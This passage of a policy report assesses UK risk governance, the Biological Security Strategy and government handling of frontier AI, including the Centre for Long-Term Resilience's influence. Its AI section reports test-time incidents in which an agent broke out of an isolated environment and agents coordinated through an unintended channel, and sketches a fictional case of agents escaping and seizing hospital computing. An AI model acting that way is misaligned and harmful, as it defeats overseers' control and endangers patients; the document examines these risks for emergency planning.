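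The Head of Resilience never became a Chief Risk Officer. In January 2025 the post-holder chaired the Resilience Steering Board, a monthly meeting of directors, who rank two grades below the permanent secretaries in charge of departments. Eighteen months later, a Cabinet Office report described the merged directorate and its purpose without mentioning a Head of Resilience. The post may have disappeared in the merger or continued under another title. The report mentions five "Chief Resilience Officers", but they work in local areas such as Cumbria and Greater Manchester and have no authority over Whitehall.

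Reform of the NSRA has been slow too. The Framework promised to use several scenarios for some risks, and Hallett asked for much the same in 2024. Officials are now reviewing the method and will apply the results from 2027. In 2025 the government began a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that considers a broader range of scenarios, including how much harm they would do and how well the country could respond. This is the nearest thing to CLTR's vulnerability assessment, but the Cabinet Office did not mention it in its 2026 report.

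### A strategy for one kind of risk

Biological security had its own strategy before the Framework. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018) covered pandemics, drug-resistant infections, deliberate attacks, laboratory accidents and research that people could misuse. In March 2021 the Integrated Review called for a refresh, a few months before CLTR published *Future Proof*.

The UK Government published the refreshed version, the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), on 12 June 2023. It aims to make the UK resilient to a spectrum of biological threats by 2030. It groups the work under four headings (understand, prevent, detect and respond) and sets 15 outcomes, each with at least one owner. For example, the UK Health Security Agency is responsible for a national surveillance network, the Ministry of Defence for microbial forensics (working out where a pathogen came from),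 and the Cabinet Office for exercises and response plans. Three departments share the outcome of reducing the spread of infectious diseases and pests, which is awkward because the strategy is supposed to make responsibility clear.

A lead minister who reports to Parliament, a senior responsible officer and a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office sit above the departments. This arrangement survived a change of government. McFadden (2024) told Parliament that the new Labour government had adopted the Strategy, which the previous Conservative government had written.

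CLTR liked this structure. In *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) were "especially delighted" by an external advisory board on chemical, biological and radiological threats. They regarded the board as the outside audit that the three lines of defence require. They asked the government to set measurable targets for every outcome by September 2023 and to commit to pursuing regulation of DNA synthesis.

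The first progress report, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), listed the short-term commitments as delivered. These commitments included early work on a Biothreats Radar, which combines official data and public reports of outbreaks around the world. Officials received a first version in May 2025. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report, fourteen departments and agencies were using it by July 2026 and relied on it during the hantavirus outbreak.

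The same report shows why CLTR wanted measurable targets. The government said it was on track to deliver all its medium-term commitments by 2028, which outsiders can't easily check. Its promise to extend a hospital metagenomics service from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30 is easier to check, and it had reached 18 sites. The service takes an average of seven hours to reach a diagnosis, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

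### Exercise PEGASUS and the pandemic strategy

In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history. Thousands of people, from first responders to ministers, took part over three main days that covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of an outbreak. The designers invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, so planners could not rely on the influenza assumptions that had misled them before 2020. The designers kept the details secret so that participants would respond as they would in a real crisis. The government planned to publish the findings in winter 2026.

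Early lessons went into the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of 25 March 2026, which runs to 2030. The UK Government said about £1 billion would pay for better access to vaccines and treatments, improved surveillance and the ability to offer testing to the whole population. Officials are also drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" so that emergency legislation is ready for any pandemic pathogen. They are preparing plans for all five main routes of transmission as well.

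It is hard to tell how much of the money is new. When the UK Government launched the 2023 Strategy, it advertised "unprecedented investment" of more than £1.5 billion a year, but Rose and colleagues could not tell whether this was newly allocated. The government has since counted more than £2 billion for its Life Sciences Sector Plan among the Strategy's achievements, although that plan is partly about economic growth. The money for a network of biosecurity centres comes to £1.83 billion: £1 billion for the animal health laboratories at Weybridge, £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down, and £250 million over the current Parliament for a third site. The government puts the third site at Harwell in its 2026 list of achievements but at Harlow elsewhere in the same report. Harlow is almost certainly correct, since the UK Health Security Agency plans its new campus there.

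Adding these figures together would be misleading, because they cover different periods and the annual total may already include some of the later items. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* (2025) identified the real test as whether investment would match the Strategy's ambition. The government has now promised the money for laboratories, but much of the construction is still to come. In July 2026, interim facilities were under construction at Weybridge, and the business case for Harlow was awaiting final approval.

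### Engineered pathogens and AI-assisted misuse

Unlike the Framework, the Strategy explicitly covers engineered pathogens. A pathogen's origin matters fairly little when responding to an outbreak. Hospitals need beds and tests whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory, and a plan based on the route of transmission works for both. Metagenomic surveillance also helps, since it can detect organisms nobody thought to test for. The government has spent £1.5 million on microbial forensics research, partly to help recognise organisms grown in a laboratory, and has run a computer-based exercise with Canada on detecting genetic engineering.

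Prevention needs measures specific to engineered pathogens, and here the government has relied on voluntary guidance that asks companies making synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. In July 2025 it said it would make the guidance statutory if necessary. A year later it had surveyed how widely companies were following the guidance and was still deciding whether to make it statutory.

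The UK Government reported in 2025 that it had set up a permanent capability to evaluate how advanced AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and had worked with companies on their own risk thresholds. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published findings on their biological abilities that December. In 2026 ministers announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, only part of which concerns biology. They also promised to look at options for legislation to reduce the risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities", when parliamentary time allowed. The government can therefore measure the danger much better than it could in 2022, but it has not yet imposed legal duties to reduce it.

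The table compares CLTR's main requests on machinery and biology with the position in July 2026.

| Request | Position in July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer with power over departments | Cabinet Office co-leads catastrophic risks, but no such officer exists | Not met |
| Independent institute reporting to Parliament | One pilot of expert panels, convened for the Cabinet Office | Not met |
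| Clear ownership of every risk | List of lead departments published, guidance on their duties delayed | Partly met |
| Assessment of long-term risks over 15–25 years | Separate analysis of chronic risks, NSRA still limited to five years | Partly met |
| Vulnerability assessments | Internal review of response capabilities and a pilot of a new method | Partly met |
| Budget for closing gaps in resilience | Funding for individual programmes, no overall budget in the 2026 report | Not met |
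| One body responsible for all biological threats | Lead minister and coordination unit, with departments still in charge of outcomes | Partly met |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Set up in 2023, now the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel | Met |
| Prize for clinical metagenomics | No prize, but a working service at 18 NHS sites | Met by other means |
| Compulsory DNA screening and regulation of synthesis machines | Voluntary guidance | Partly met |

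### How much of this was CLTR's doing

CLTR had access to the officials writing the Biological Security Strategy. Rose and colleagues answered the government's call for evidence and then attended a series of roundtables with those officials. Rose and colleagues listed the lead minister, the senior responsible officer and the leadership council among the commitments that reflected their organisations' recommendations. This is good evidence that officials heard the proposals, but weaker evidence that the proposals changed what they did.

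Dowden wrote in the Cabinet Office's *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), a letter to a Commons committee, that the new Strategy "does not seek to reinvent" the 2018 framework but updates it, in particular for the lessons of COVID-19. He singled out one improvement, clearer leadership and accountability. CLTR had asked for exactly that, so it may have influenced this change, but the government had also learned the same lesson from the pandemic, as the Resilience Framework had made plain.

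The scale of the spending also points to the pandemic as its cause. CLTR's priced proposals for biology came to a few million pounds. COVID-19 had cost the government an estimated £376 billion, so ministers did not need a think tank to persuade them to rebuild laboratories.

DNA screening is a more likely example of CLTR's influence. COVID-19 was not an obvious reason to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and CLTR had raised the subject in 2021, well before the government published its guidance. The government says it acted on the recommendation of the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, the successor to a council that CLTR had also proposed. But CLTR's co-authors at Cambridge and at an international biosecurity organisation also wanted screening, so the credit probably belongs to the field as a whole.

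The Inquiry influenced the central machinery more than CLTR did. By the middle of 2023, CLTR, the Lords committee and the Joint Committee had all asked for stronger independent checks, but ministers kept the existing model. They offered the expert panels only after Hallett's statutory inquiry into a national disaster had asked for an independent body, and they still did not create that body. Ministers were willing to give departments more data, money and expert advice, but they consistently refused to give anyone outside government a permanent right to judge the departments' plans.

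## How UK practice has treated frontier AI

Officials had no scored scenario or existing strategy for frontier AI, as they had for pandemics, so they first had to decide what kind of risk it was. The government has treated AI mainly as a chronic risk that makes other emergencies worse, and has left the most capable models to specialist bodies outside the resilience system.

### AI in the registers

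The UK Government's 2023 *National Risk Register* mentioned AI in its foreword as a technology that brought opportunities and "a number of risks". The fullest official account came two years later in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which has an entry on AI among its 26. The Government focused the entry on frontier models and warned that progress could outpace safety measures, but most of the text concerns biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse material, and the loss of jobs and of the taxes workers pay.

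The entry links AI to two acute risks, both involving intentional harm. Frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon, and it might make cyber attacks more sophisticated. Surprisingly, the entry does not mention loss of control, even though the UK had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety twenty months earlier. In that declaration, governments warned of "unintended issues of control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

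The AI entry has no likelihood score, impact score or lead department. Officials thought probability-based methods were poorly suited to slow, systemic risks, and a single score for "the impact of AI" would mean little. But the entry gives planners little to act on. One of its three example mitigations, the NHS AI Lab, brings health providers together with technology companies and has little bearing on frontier models.

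The 2026 register contains 95 risks, up from 89 the year before, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). Defence Online (2026) counted seven additions and one removal, the threat to Russian gas supplies. The additions include cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, interference in democracy, and a "digital resilience failure" that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. None of the additions the government announced is an AI scenario. In its guide to the register, the government says AI automates cyber attacks and makes them easier for newcomers to launch.

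A new rule requires risk owners to show how chronic risks, such as AI, affect their acute risks. The department responsible for the risk of an attack on the water system must therefore consider attackers who use AI. The rule does not help with emergencies that are missing from the register, because no department has an entry to revise.

### A separate register for AI

On 20 February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer on 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which covered security, defence, the economy and society and included loss-of-control scenarios.

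Jarvis did not describe the scenarios, how likely they were, or who would respond to them. The government may have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but those reasons are weaker for accidents. The public register exists so that hospitals, power companies and councils can plan, and they cannot do so knowing only that scenarios exist. The classified NSRA might contain an AI scenario that the public version leaves out, though Jarvis did not suggest that it did.

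DSIT answered related questions on 5 March. When asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, Kanishka Narayan (2026), then a junior minister at DSIT, described research on the problem but named no coordinating mechanism. DSIT did have a Central AI Risk Function, set up in autumn 2023 to coordinate work on AI risks, including loss of control. Narayan made no commitment when asked whether he would publish an AI Security Strategy. He gave the same reply, word for word, when asked what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI.

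### The AI Security Institute

The research Narayan described comes from the AI Security Institute. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. According to Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), it has more than a hundred technical experts. They test advanced models, design ways to stop a model from undermining human control, and fund research on making AI systems follow human intentions. One funding scheme, the Alignment Project, will distribute up to £27 million.

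The Institute is much larger than the fellowship scheme that CLTR proposed in 2021, and it has given ministers early warning. In December 2025, it reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. Tests it published in May 2026 showed that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of this trend. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) gave Parliament these results on 7 September.

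If the doubling continued, the length of those tasks would grow about 28-fold over the register's two-year window for malicious risks and about 4,000-fold over its five-year window for accidents. The trend may well not last that long, but an estimate of likelihood could still go out of date quickly.

The Institute's expertise doesn't make it responsible for an emergency plan. In January 2025, ministers said they intended to make the Institute a statutory body, but a year later they had published no AI safety legislation.

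### CLTR's programme for AI emergencies

In August 2023, CLTR and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for policymakers. It argued that the UK was not resilient enough to AI risks and proposed measures covering the whole life of an AI system. These aimed to help government see what was happening, spread good practice and give companies reasons to follow it.

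CLTR focused on the first aim in a later report. It warned that DSIT might not hear about many AI incidents, from failures in public services to deliberate misuse, and asked for a stronger reporting system, according to UKAuthority.

CLTR published its most detailed proposals in *Preparing for AI Security Incidents* in September 2025. Tommy Shaffer Shane, CLTR's director of AI policy, made 34 recommendations for the government's promised AI bill. Gevao summarises the main ones in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In a crisis, the government would be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would join regular exercises. The government would also publish an AI Security Strategy, modelled on the Biological Security Strategy.

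Shaffer Shane told TIME that preparing for emergencies meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". This brought CLTR closer to the Framework, which also concentrates on preparing for consequences. CLTR wanted more prevention, so this was a large concession. It was perhaps a realistic one, since most leading developers are American and the Trump administration was hostile to rules that regulate models directly, such as the European Union's AI Act.

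CLTR wanted emergency plans, and the government had already commissioned the research organisation RAND to study them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on how to detect it, and that governments consider compulsory reporting. In February 2026, CLTR followed its own report with a paper on who in government should be responsible for loss of control.

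### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

CLTR said in its 2025 report that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. Ministers do have one very broad power, under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, to make emergency regulations. They can use it when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy, communications or health services. The event can start abroad.

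The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property and banning specified activities. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them.

On paper, ministers could order a company in the UK to switch off a model or hand over its records. CLTR's claim is too strong if it means no such power exists, but it is persuasive about speed and preparation. Shaffer Shane feared that ministers would pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". Part 2 applies only when an emergency has begun or is about to begin, so ministers can't use it to make companies report warning signs months earlier. Officials would also have to write technical orders within hours for systems they might not understand.

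Enforcement is another weakness. The longest prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months, and a developer with no staff or equipment in the UK could ignore them. An AI bill would be equally hard to enforce abroad, although it could set penalties that mattered to any company wanting British customers. Ministers also have little experience of using Part 2, because even for COVID-19 they relied on public health law and the Coronavirus Act 2020 instead.

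Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and plan for them. Utilities and transport operators must cooperate with them. AI developers have no such duties.

### An incident without an attacker

Suppose a software company tells a group of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, to cut the cost of running an online service. The agents exploit an unknown flaw, get out of the company's systems and take over computers in data centres that hospitals use. By evening, hospitals in three regions have lost their patient records, though nobody intended any harm.

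The hospital failure is fictional, but the earlier steps resemble real events. In his September statement, Narayan described incidents from that summer reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel their operators had not intended. All the incidents happened during testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced.

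The health department would look after the hospitals, but it is less clear who would be responsible for the agents. DSIT had the AI risk register in February, but by September Narayan was speaking for the Cabinet Office, and by October he was attending cabinet. The Cabinet Office could take over the response if the crisis spread far enough, but it is harder to say who should have prepared for it. In March, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found a "distinct lack of clarity" over which departments were responsible for which aspects of national security.

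The time window depends on whether the risk is malicious. No person meant harm, so the five-year window for accidents should apply, even though the hospitals' experience would be much like a cyber attack. None of the likely categories fits well:

| | Cyber attack | Digital resilience failure | AI as a chronic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cause | Someone who means harm | An accident or system failure | Gradual change |
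| Time window | Two years | Five years | None fixed |
| Basis for likelihood | Attackers' intent and capability, targets' vulnerability | Data and modelling | No likelihood score |
| Main problem in this case | No human attacker whose intent analysts can judge | Agents may keep acting while engineers make repairs | No emergency scenario |

Plans for the consequences would be useful whichever category officials chose. A hospital that can work on paper after an IT failure can do the same if the agents cause the failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new digital scenario covers the loss of communications, emergency services and payments. Stopping the agents would require a different plan for finding every copy, cutting off its computing power and checking that none remained. The government is still developing that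 capability and will fund it with part of the £115 million that ministers announced for defences against AI threats.

Ministers would use the legal powers in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Before they could direct an order at anyone, they would need to know whose agents these were and which model the agents ran on. CLTR's proposed reporting duty would help most at this stage, because the company might notice strange behaviour well before the hospitals did.

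### Whether AI is a chronic risk

The government has good reasons to classify AI as a chronic risk. Many of AI's effects are gradual, and an AI emergency would probably reach the public as a cyber attack, a power cut or an outbreak, all of which are already in the register, so a separate entry might count the same harm twice. Experts also disagree about when, if ever, AI systems will be able to undermine human control, so officials would have little evidence for a reasonable worst-case scenario and might prepare for the wrong thing. Narayan said that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, which suggests that ordinary cyber security is the right remedy.

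The House of Lords Library distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising systems properly, from active loss, in which a system undermines human control. Passive loss could happen slowly, as people came to trust automated decisions too much, and would be a chronic risk by the government's definition.

Active loss of control could be a sudden emergency, which makes it an acute risk, and the government has described it in similar terms. The Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, that a major incident involving AI agents could happen faster and spread wider than the incidents governments normally plan for.

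Officials could plan for an AI accident without a precedent by assuming a few basic features, as planners can for "disease X", the unknown pathogen already on the register. After the summer of 2026, they also had real incidents to work from. Double counting is a fair worry about scores but less so about plans, because plans for a flooded hospital or a failed water supply don't cover how to shut down an AI agent.

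Narayan also told Parliament that every organisation affected over the summer had met the cyber security standards in its jurisdiction. If better practice would have prevented the incidents, those standards were too low.

The government could treat AI as both a chronic and an acute risk. It already treats climate change as a chronic risk and gives floods and heatwaves their own acute entries. It could leave AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis and add one acute scenario for a severe accident, with an owner and a list of the capabilities responders would need.

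### Legislation and cyber defence in 2026

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech that July. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one. By December 2025, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, preferred to legislate in specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". In March 2026, Narayan said the government would legislate on AI where there was evidence of serious gaps. In October, he said at Imperial College London that it would "legislate wherever necessary".

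Ministers are now working mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require critical services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats. On 12 October, they said they would explore strengthening the bill and the wider rules to cover loss of control, and would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported. This would give CLTR only part of what it wanted, because the bill is aimed at the organisations that a runaway agent might damage, while CLTR's main proposals concern the companies that develop the models. The government left the details to later talks with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators.

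Parliament also received an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is another opportunity to add powers over AI companies. The government has asked for views on the Act but considers it broadly fit for purpose, and the change it publicised in July was a larger role for regional mayors.

The government has moved fastest on cyber defence. In July it promised a National Cyber Action Plan in response to faster and larger attacks, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026). Two pilots using frontier AI helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and ministers decided in October to extend the work. The National Cyber Security Centre is developing Cyber Shield, a national AI-enabled defence programme, and is working with the AI Security Institute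 on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These measures should help against criminals who use AI and agents that escape their operators' control. But Narayan warned that the country's defences were "likely" to be breached, according to Collins's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026).

The October measures on incident reporting and response resemble what CLTR proposed a year earlier. But RAND had recommended similar steps to the government before CLTR's report, and ministers acted only after a summer of incidents, so it is hard to tell how much CLTR influenced the measures.
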